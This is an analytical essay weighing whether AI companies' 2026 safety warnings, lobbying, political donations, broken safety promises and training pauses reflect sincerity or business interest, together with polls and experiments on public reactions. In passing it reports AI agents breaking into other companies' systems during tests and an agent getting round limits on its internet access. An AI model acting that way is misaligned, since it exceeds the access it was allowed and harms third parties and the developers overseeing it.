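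OpenAI wrote that paper eight months before the extinction statement, so Altman did not go back on his signature. But in May 2023, days before he signed, he told reporters in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the Act. He withdrew the threat almost at once. OpenAI acted like an ordinary firm avoiding a cost, since a company that wanted regulation to burden its rivals or end a race between developers had little reason to ask for lighter duties on its own product.

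California's SB 1047 was the first serious test in the United States. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire an independent auditor every year. The state could have sued them over failures that led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that such rules belonged in federal law and that the bill would drive engineers out of California. More than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google, wrote to the governor supporting the bill.

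Anthropic asked in July 2024 for amendments, some of which weakened the bill. It wanted the state to sue only once a catastrophe had happened or was imminent, and legislators to drop a planned agency for supervising developers. Legislators made several of these changes. Amodei then wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

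Anthropic's amendments moved SB 1047 away from fixed procedures and towards liability after the fact. A large firm trying to burden small ones would want fixed procedures. The amendments also left Anthropic freer to choose its own precautions, which any company would like. By November 2026 Amodei was asking for the government to have the power to stop a developer before any harm occurs, which he had resisted in 2024. He attributes the change to more dangerous models. Elon Musk supported SB 1047 outright, although his company xAI was building a data centre large enough to train models the bill would have covered.

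Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and requires much less. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. Legislators removed a requirement for independent audits before the final vote. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any developer covered. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before Newsom signed it. In August, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat developers as compliant with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have spared OpenAI separate state duties.

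Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, since the bill mostly required what it and its closest competitors already did. The law still helped a company worried about a race, because it kept competitors from quietly dropping those practices. It has not constrained Anthropic much. thezvi points out that the company wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that developers will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real".

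The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable damage, with fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Jack Clark of Anthropic criticised it that month as too broad and a possible risk to smaller companies, although it applied only to developers that had spent heavily on training. After months of industry lobbying, Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition of amendments that weakened it, bringing it close to California's SB 53 and cutting the largest fine to $3 million. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the result and repeated that they wanted a federal law.

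Two other California bills concern who checks the developers. SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the state license private bodies to certify AI models, and the original version gave certified developers some protection from lawsuits over injuries. A company that wanted safety rules mainly to protect itself would find that bargain attractive, but Amodei's November position on liability rules out such a bargain. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and set standards for their conduct. It would mostly burden auditors, but developers would lose some freedom to choose a lenient one.

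In these cases, the companies were friendlier to bills that required less of them. Amodei's 2026 proposals are an exception, but they are still only proposals. A better test will come when a bill with the same terms is close to passing and Anthropic's lobbyists have to say which clauses they could accept losing.

### Lobbying and election money

American companies have to disclose what they spend on lobbying the federal government. OpenAI reported $260,000 for 2023, $1.76 million for 2024 and about $3 million for 2025. Anthropic reported $280,000, $720,000 and just over $3 million for the same years. Meta, which lobbies on many subjects besides AI, spent about $26 million in 2025. These totals don't show whether the companies lobbied for or against regulation, because the filings list the bills a company lobbied on but not the side it took.

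Donations to campaign groups are easier to interpret. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs launched in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national standard that overrides state laws. Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026) reports that Greg Brockman and his wife Anna gave it $25 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and their firm, which owns part of OpenAI, gave $50 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026) reports that the group's advertisements were to focus on subjects such as jobs and immigration, even if that meant never mentioning AI.

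OpenAI describes the Brockmans' gift as personal. In *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (1 June 2026), the company distanced itself from outside political groups and denied directing Leading the Future or having any view into its operations. Transformer's *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future* objects that the post left out the role of Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, in setting up the group. OpenAI's own lobbying had also matched the group's position. Fortune (2025) noted at the group's launch that both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had supported a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected.

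Brockman has written that being in favour of AI "does not mean being anti-regulation", and a person can consistently want federal limits on superintelligence while opposing fifty sets of state rules. But Leading the Future, which he funded, went beyond opposing state rules. It backed congressional candidates who campaigned against "heavy-handed" regulation of AI in general, and it opposed Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, which OpenAI had publicly welcomed.

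Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July to Public First Action, an advocacy group with two linked super PACs. *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (Axios, 2026) lists the group's aims, which include more openness from AI companies, export controls on AI chips, and no federal override of state laws without a strong federal standard. Anthropic (2026) wrote in its July announcement that neither gift could be used to influence an election. The restriction matters less than it seems, because a group that receives $40 million for public education can raise other money for campaigns. Amodei also gave $1 million of his own to the linked super PACs, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

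The two networks took opposite sides when Bores ran for Congress in a Democratic primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). He came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Sledge's slightly lower count, from election filings, puts the two sides' spending on this race at $21.3 million, or 42% of everything they spent in primaries. Both networks then became cautious, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future's largest expenditure on such a race was $4.8 million for a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost.

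Some OpenAI employees funded political opposition to the company's president, Greg Brockman. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that seven employees gave more than $215,000 to Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that supports tighter rules on frontier developers. That is less than 1% of what Brockman and his wife gave. Employees' arguments had more effect than their donations. The couple had pledged a second $25 million, but Brockman told staff in the autumn that he no longer planned to give it. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him calling the matter "so much of a distraction". *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026), which draws on internal messages, attributes his decision to pressure from employees.

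Meta's spending matches its public position. It announced $65 million for state-level super PACs, and its chief executive has never claimed to want strict regulation. Anthropic's spending also matches its position, but its $40 million gift is about one two-thousandth of what it raised in its stock-market listing, so it could easily afford the gift whether it was frightened of AI or hoped to gain from regulation. Brockman's case is more informative. He paid to defeat a legislator who had written a mild safety law, and a year later he signed a statement calling for limits on superintelligence.

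### Promises that did not last

Musk registered xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, thirteen days before the date on the pause letter he signed, and announced the company in July. The letter asked for a six-month halt only to systems stronger than GPT-4, so a new company with no model would have lost nothing and might have caught up. Musk had warned about AI for nine years by then, so he may have been sincere about the danger, but signing required no sacrifice and could have helped his business. In September 2026 he endorsed Amodei's essay with the words "Dario is right". As Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* observes, he named no policy he would accept, and xAI had raised $20 billion to build faster.

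In July 2023, five weeks after the extinction statement, OpenAI set up a team to work on controlling superintelligent systems and pledged it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for computing power and never came close to providing the promised share. Outsiders couldn't measure that share, so they learned of the shortfall only when people left.

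Anthropic's best-known promise was to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities outran its safeguards. It made this promise in its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which set out the safeguards it would need before building more capable models. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy and removed the commitment to pause in cases where it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, less careful ones would build the most advanced models. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it reserved the right to relax some safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

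Patell and Guest's argument about promises of restraint predicts this, because Anthropic had more to lose by keeping its pledge as its models became more valuable. By Amodei's account, the company had its Mythos model ready that same month. The race explanation also predicts that a company will refuse to stop alone. But Anthropic could have foreseen in 2023 that it would have competitors, and it still made the pledge and gained the benefit to its reputation.

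Google DeepMind's chief executive signed the extinction statement, but Google has been slower than Anthropic to disclose problems. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety documentation for the model some weeks later. In September 2026 it disclosed that a Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May, but only after the *Wall Street Journal* asked about it, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In July Anthropic found three similar break-ins by its own models by reviewing 141,000 test runs, and announced them itself. Its announcement came nine days after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, when reporters were bound to start asking other developers about similar incidents.

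### Pauses and withheld models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic slowed parts of their work in 2026. In the table, pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and reinforcement learning is a later stage in which it learns by trial and reward.

| Act of restraint | Cost to the company | Who vouches for it | Voluntary or forced |
|---|---|---|---|
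| Anthropic kept Mythos from general release, February to June | Much of a lead of several months, by Amodei's estimate | The release date is public; the cost is his own estimate | Voluntary, because of the model's skill at hacking |
| OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning, August | Two weeks, and longer for its largest planned run | OpenAI | Forced by the Hugging Face attack |
| Anthropic suspended riskier training tasks and outside hacking tests, August | Several weeks of that work | Anthropic | Forced by its models' break-ins |
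| OpenAI paused training of its most capable models, September | Not disclosed | OpenAI | Forced, after an agent got round limits on internet access |
| OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Sales from a release planned for October | OpenAI and press reports | Partly forced; internal tests and researchers' concerns came amid public incidents |
| Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, November | At least six weeks | Anthropic, including in its prospectus | Voluntary, by its own account |
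| Anthropic began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to build the next, November | Two weeks for each such model | Anthropic | Voluntary |

The forced pauses are weak evidence of motive. Any company whose software had broken into another firm's computers would stop to find out why, if only because it might be sued. OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because the model was close to release and the faults had appeared in OpenAI's own tests. But a model that ignores the limits of its task is also a worse product, and business customers might have refused it.

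Anthropic's delayed release of Mythos comes closest to the costly signal described earlier, a delay to a finished and valuable model. In an October post quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei wrote that holding it back had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Outsiders can confirm that the general release came in June, but they can't confirm how much an earlier release would have earned. If Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve an expensive model to everyone that spring, it gave up less than he thinks. The delay also brought Anthropic months of publicity about a model too dangerous to sell freely, which would suit a company using danger as advertising.

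### The six-week delay

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that he denied any incident had prompted the decision. The company was moving more than 100 employees to safety and security projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own use of one while testing continued, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*.

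Amodei argued that six weeks is a long time when only a few months separate the leading American companies. If the nearest competitor is three months behind, the delay uses up nearly half of the lead. Anthropic probably lost less ground than that, because smaller research projects continued and customers had just received new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Much of the work also protects Anthropic's own property. A thief who copied the weights of its best model could give a competitor the results of an enormous investment, so even a company with no interest in public safety would have reason to pay to prevent theft.

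Tech Trenches, a newsletter sceptical of the exercise, asks how anyone outside Anthropic would know that the delay had happened. Nobody outside had seen the original November date, and the company decides when its safeguards are good enough for training to begin. But the newsletter also found that Anthropic had already told investors about the delay. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, the company said it had recently chosen to postpone pretraining a frontier model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. It also warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and cost it revenue.

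The prospectus makes Anthropic's claim more credible, because a false statement to investors can lead to lawsuits and penalties, and because the company made the statement before selling its shares, when bad news could have lowered the price. But it weakens the idea that Amodei's essay was itself a sacrifice, since shareholders had already accepted the cost he was publicising. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the announcement. This is weak evidence about whether the delay was expensive, because investors already knew of it and funds that track a major share index had to buy the stock that day.

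The new 14-day wait has similar limits. It is an experiment, it exempts work on alignment, security and safety, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work. It is also much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to impose on every frontier developer. The difference makes sense because a company in a race will accept a small disadvantage alone and a larger one if its competitors must accept it too. Earlier in the year, according to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had offered to slow down only if every rival did the same, so the November measures were a real change.

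Embedded evaluators were supposed to check such claims. Anthropic committed to them in September, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi, both companies have let evaluators in, but to protect their trade secrets they have not given the full employee-like access they promised. He still considers the arrangement useful. This reluctance is understandable, but it means that outsiders still depend on the companies where checking would matter most.

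### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Individuals can give up more than companies, relative to what they have. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British pretraining researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In seven posts on X, which drew about 170 million views, he wrote that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives". *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei published his first pacing essay four days after the resignation.

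Coxon had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier that year because of its reputation for safety. In an interview with the *Wall Street Journal*, summarised in Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he described Anthropic's safety efforts as sincere. He had concluded that no company could build AI beyond human abilities responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His description of Anthropic deserves some weight because he was leaving in protest and had reason to say the opposite. It also supports the race explanation, in which well-meaning companies still compromise on safety.

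Critics soon questioned how spontaneous the resignation was. Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) relayed a claim that he had spent less than two months at Anthropic. It also reported that he had received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from a foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, who funds work on AI risk and has invested in Anthropic. Several well-known advocates of AI safety reposted his thread within fifteen minutes, which could mean they had arranged it or that they follow the subject closely. Townhall granted that none of this necessarily disproved what he said.

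Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley, then reported that a communications firm called DEY. had worked with Coxon on media appearances, citing two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September. Coxon had answered "Not at all" when the Fox News host Bret Baier asked whether he had worked with any third parties. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* adds that neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires, and that the report did not dispute his claims about AI. The firm's clients have included Eliezer Yudkowsky and Timnit Gebru, who disagree sharply about extinction risk, so its involvement alone doesn't show which side Coxon takes.

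If the report is accurate, Coxon's answer was misleading, unless he thought he was being asked whether somebody had put him up to resigning. That gives readers a reason to be more careful with claims that rest on his word alone, such as his account of what executives say in private. A short stay at Anthropic would weaken that account further, though he had also worked at OpenAI. Professional help with publicity partly explains why his warning spread so much further than earlier ones, but it does not reduce what he gave up by leaving before a record stock-market listing.

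Coxon's resignation was useful to the companies he criticised. According to an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News, they saw his post as a chance to highlight their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders. Coxon had called for a pause, and Amodei answered with a plan that let Anthropic keep training models.

### Conduct and the competing explanations

Few of these acts fit only one explanation, and different people at the same company sometimes support different ones.

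| Explanation | Conduct it predicts | Conduct that fits | Conduct that does not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Support for rules that cost rivals more, or that replace stricter ones | Anthropic backed SB 53, which mostly required what it already did; Brockman funded a campaign for a light national standard | OpenAI and Google opposed SB 1047; Amodei defends stricter state laws and full liability |
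| Advertising | Dramatic warnings with little sacrifice | Anthropic won publicity for a delay it had already disclosed to investors | Anthropic kept Mythos from most customers for months; it announced its own models' break-ins |
| Distraction | Support for rules on catastrophes in place of rules on present harms | Anthropic backed SB 53, which concerns catastrophic risk | OpenAI, Google and Meta fought SB 1047, which also concerned catastrophes |
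| Race | Support for rules that bind everyone, and refusal to stop alone | Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause alone and asked for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days | OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which would have bound its closest rivals too |
| Sincerity | Costly restraint before an incident forces it, and support for demanding rules | Anthropic held back Mythos and postponed pretraining; Coxon resigned | OpenAI did not deliver the computing power it had promised for safety; Brockman paid to defeat a co-author of the RAISE Act |

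## Experiments and polls on how the public responds

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants to test whether extinction warnings make people worry less about present harms such as biased software or lost jobs.

Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, that presented AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. The headlines were real, but Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing various outcomes, how likely each outcome was within ten years,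 or what impact it would have.

The extinction headlines raised concern about extinction, increasing ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms, compared with the control group. These numbers would be negative if the extinction warnings distracted people from immediate harms.

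| Rating of immediate harms | February 2024 (3,000 Americans) | May 2024 (1,500 Americans, 1,500 Britons) | June 2024 (4,800 Americans) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact if they happened (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The only negative result, the fall of 0.42 in May, narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing many hypotheses. It did not recur in June with a larger American sample. Based on the June figures, the true effect on perceived impact was probably between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4, so a large distraction effect is unlikely, though a small one is possible. The opposite claim, that extinction warnings make people more worried about present harms, also has weak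 support, since the February rise was the only positive result that remained significant after the correction.

In the June experiment, participants in every group, including those shown five headlines about extinction, thought AI was both more able and more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

These results are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but critics such as Kayser-Bril also argue that institutions get distracted. A participant can rate every danger highly, whereas newspapers have limited front-page space and parliamentary committees have limited time for hearings. The extinction statement could therefore lead officials to neglect discrimination even if no reader became less worried about discrimination. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines, not to years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi varied the danger that people read about,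 not the person warning of it, so they did not test whether an executive's name matters.

### Messages that people say would move them to act

Concern about extinction doesn't necessarily lead people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 American adults which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages chosen at random from the 18.

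Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most demographic groups, and people aged 18 to 24 placed it only fourth of six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly with Trump voters and the oldest respondents. The jobs theme may be less useful to campaigners than its score suggests, because people in the team's focus groups rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with politics, and many thought it was up to them to retrain.

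This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from rating everything as very important, but it produces only a ranking. Some theme would have come first and another last whether the 18 messages moved people strongly or not at all. The test had no control group, so it can't show whether a message about extinction makes people more willing to act than no message at all. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, and saying they would sign a petition took no effort.

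Each theme had only three messages, so one weak message could lower the whole theme's score. This happened to mental health, where a message about an AI therapist making someone doubt what was real did badly. People chose the other two mental health messages as most compelling about as often as they chose them as least compelling.

Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, so the team had an interest in the subject. They write that early warnings of mortal danger had moved them to act, but they report that such warnings fail with most people. To explain this, they suggest that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and engage poorly with dangers they can't relate to their own lives. They acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these explanations in the case of AI.

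The ranking fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that people worry more about immediate harms. It also makes extinction a strange choice of topic for a company trying to alarm the general public, because jobs and children would work better. The companies may have been addressing investors or officials instead, and these tests included neither group.

A master's student at the University of Oxford studied how the tone of a warning affects people. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article. All three articles explained that future AI systems might cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One described only the dangers, another stressed promising work on reducing them, and the third moved from fear to hope.

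The frightening article raised people's estimates of existential risk the most. Nine percent of its readers gave the highest of seven ratings, compared with 2% of the control group. It also increased support for a six-month pause the most. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful article, but the differences between the three articles were not significant. Readers of the hopeful article found it more credible than readers of the frightening article found theirs, and they were more inclined to think that regulation would work.

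If this is right, a warning makes people want to halt AI mainly by frightening them, but it makes them want regulation partly by persuading them that regulation can succeed. By that reasoning, the detailed proposals in Amodei's 2026 essays are better suited to winning support for a law than the one-sentence extinction statement. But the evidence is thin. The student wrote only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the results. She also compared people's reported emotions with their opinions, which can't prove that the emotions caused the opinions. She acknowledged that she had tested too many things without robust hypotheses and had struggled to choose her statistical methods.

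### Whether the messenger matters

Engagious, an American firm that runs focus groups, tested scripts about AI risk on 28 and 29 July 2026 and again on 13 and 20 August. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial up or down as they listen to show their reactions moment by moment. The participants were conservative and liberal men and women. According to *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), the July script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to fear catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

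In August, the firm replaced the three executives with an account of how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Most participants hadn't heard of the breach, and many were horrified. It gave people who might have dismissed talk of catastrophe as fearmongering a real case to consider. Engagious reports that the change had a "sizable persuasive effect".

These tests can't establish that an event persuades people better than an authority does, though it is plausible, because the August script differed in other ways too. The firm had dropped a claim that AI makes people dumber, which participants rejected because they didn't feel dumber, and argued instead that AI is dehumanising. It also openly admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. News about AI had continued between the two rounds, and participants weren't randomly assigned to the scripts.

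The groups were probably also small. Engagious gives no numbers, but if 20 conservatives took part in each round, the shares convinced in July and August would have to differ by about 31 percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual 95% level, even if the participants were a random sample of American conservatives. Engagious doesn't name a client in its summary, but it describes the work as a search for a "compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails" and calls the rival script the opposition's. A firm with that aim has a reason to report that its second script fixed the problem with its first.

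The July script also named three very different men together. Conservatives may have distrusted Altman and Amodei, or Musk, or any technology executive, and the result does not distinguish between these explanations. The firm also found that participants in July supported six specific measures, such as incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This finding may matter more to someone trying to pass a law.

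A larger but less controlled study considered Musk alone. For Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, in their own words* (2026), 1,087 American adults recorded spoken answers to open questions in March and April 2026. One question quoted Musk's claim that AI is a greater danger than nuclear warheads and asked whether people trusted him to manage the risk. Many took the warning seriously, but a majority did not trust him. Several people pointed out, unprompted, the contradiction of warning about AI while building it. A sizeable minority thought his intelligence and record made him better placed than most to manage the risk.

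The published question order suggests a reason for caution. Four questions earlier, respondents heard that Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company, had produced and publicly shared more than 23,000 sexualised images of children. Their low opinion of Musk as a guardian of safety may reflect this and have little to do with his warnings.

The same survey offers slight evidence that people respond when a company takes a stand that harms its own interests. Respondents heard that Anthropic had refused to let the military use its technology for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, and that the government had then blacklisted the company and signed a deal with OpenAI. Anthropic's refusal, an action rather than a statement, won praise across party lines, and some people treated the blacklisting as a point in the company's favour. But Slingshot had no comparison group that heard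 about the refusal without the penalty, so it can't show that the penalty impressed people.

The nearest proper experiment on a chief executive's influence concerns a religious freedom law rather than AI. Indiana passed the law in 2015. Critics expected it to permit discrimination against gay people, and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, objected publicly. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel, two business school professors, asked Americans for their opinion of the law. Some, chosen at random, first read an objection attributed to Cook, a politician or nobody in particular. Reading the objection lowered support for the law. Cook's name was about as effective as a politician's, but the objection also worked without a name, so much of the effect came from the argument. In a separate test, reading about Cook's position made people more inclined to buy Apple products, especially if they supported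 same-sex marriage.

The increase in intended purchases gives some support to the idea that a public stance can be good advertising. But Cook wasn't warning people about the iPhone, and Apple had little to gain or lose from the Indiana law, so people had no reason to discount his words as they might discount Altman's. His stance also appealed to customers who already shared it, whereas a warning about AI may worry potential customers.

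None of these studies randomly assigned people to hear the same warning about AI from either an AI executive or an independent scientist, so claims that executives' signatures make warnings more persuasive, or discredit them, are mostly guesswork. Researchers could easily test this by showing one group a warning signed by Amodei, a second group the same words signed by a professor with no ties to an AI company, and a third group the same words unsigned. If about half of people agree with the warning, each group would need nearly 1,600 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. The three groups together would be about as large as Hoes and Gilardi's June experiment.

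### Trust in AI companies

Polls on whom people trust offer some indirect evidence of how they respond to different messengers. In a survey published by the Future of Life Institute, 2,000 American adults chose the sources they most trusted for guidance on AI safety in September and October 2025 (Bryson Gillette, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development*, 2025). The most trusted sources included AI researchers at universities, international bodies, researchers at non-profits and independent technology journalists. One in five people trusted nobody, as did 30% of those who were very concerned about AI's long-term effects.

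The 15% of respondents who knew least about what AI can already do trusted AI company executives and engineers as much as they trusted researchers at universities and non-profits. An executive's warning might therefore be most persuasive to the people least able to judge it, but this subgroup was small and the survey did not test how people respond to warnings.

Many people already distrusted AI companies before the warnings of 2026. In an August 2023 YouGov poll for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, which favours regulation, 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. The figure comes from a list of polls compiled by Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that also wants AI regulation. In June 2025, Trippenbach's foundation surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Of the respondents,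 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, while 33% thought they did.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trusted businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% a year earlier. Among those aged 18 to 29, the share fell from 30% to 20%. But the question covers all businesses, including banks with chatbots and employers that use AI to screen job applications, so it is a poor measure of trust in the people who sign letters about AI risk.

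Even a poll question about trust in Altman or Amodei would not show how far people believe their warnings. Someone who distrusts OpenAI to police itself may, for that reason, believe Altman when he says that its models could be dangerous. Someone else may trust Anthropic's engineers to build safe products and think that Amodei exaggerates. Many of Slingshot's respondents took Musk's warning seriously but did not trust him to deal with the danger.

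Reuters and the pollster Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults over four days ending on 20 September 2026, just after Amodei's first pacing essay and Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% had followed news of AI companies' appeals to slow down. It also reports that 73% worried the companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and that most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

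None of these figures measures whether people thought the companies were sincere. Someone who believed Amodei's essay could worry that the companies were doing too little, and so could someone who thought it was a publicity stunt. Pollsters seem not to have asked about sincerity directly that autumn. It would be useful for them to ask whether people think the companies want a slowdown mainly because they fear the technology, mainly because it would help their business, or both.

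There is also no good evidence that the September warnings changed many minds. The share of Americans who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos first asked in March. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Poll* gives the September poll's margin of error as three percentage points. If the August poll was about as large, the margin for the difference between them would be about four points, so the rise could be chance. Even a real increase could have come from the Hugging Face breach or Coxon's posts rather than from what the chief executives wrote. AI was already unpopular in March, when Axios cited an NBC News poll of 1,000 voters in which only 26% viewed it positively.

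### Agreement and salience

In June 2023, soon after the extinction statement appeared, the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked about 2,400 American adults for their opinion of it and found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

In a later survey with a new sample, Rethink Priorities asked people to explain their answers, and 31% disagreed with the statement this time. Of those who disagreed, 36% wrote that other problems were more important, 23% that AI would not cause extinction, and 22% that it was not yet a threat. Only 3% dismissed the idea as science fiction. Younger people were much more likely than older people to mention other priorities (43% against 28%), and many respondents brought up climate change, which the statement does not mention.

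Many of those who disagreed may therefore have been rejecting the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war rather than the idea that AI is dangerous. Some of them might still support rules on AI. Their explanations should be treated with some caution, as Rethink Priorities warned, because people asked for a reason often make one up afterwards. The organisation also didn't code the comments of people who agreed, so the survey is less informative about what they thought they were endorsing.

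Later polls found widespread support for slowing AI down, but the amount depends heavily on the question.

| Poll | Date | What people were offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, United States | August 2023 | Slowing down AI development | 72% preferred it |
| Bryson Gillette, United States | September to October 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Just under two-thirds in favour |
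| Public First for Politico, six countries | 13 to 15 September 2026 | A pause to reduce risks, or further development for its benefits | 45% to 51% for a pause; 31% to 40% for continuing |
| Reuters/Ipsos, United States | September 2026 | Slowing down as a good or a bad thing | 55% good; 13% bad |
| AP-NORC, United States | Published October 2026 | AI development as too fast, about right or too slow | 64% too fast; 27% about right; 8% too slow |

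Support for a pause was lowest in the Politico poll, which set the risks directly against what people would give up. Public First, which is not the Anthropic-funded advocacy group Public First Action, surveyed more than 2,000 people in each of six countries: the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany and Spain. Support was highest in Britain, at only 51%, though Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*, a Romanian report, describes a majority as wanting a pause.

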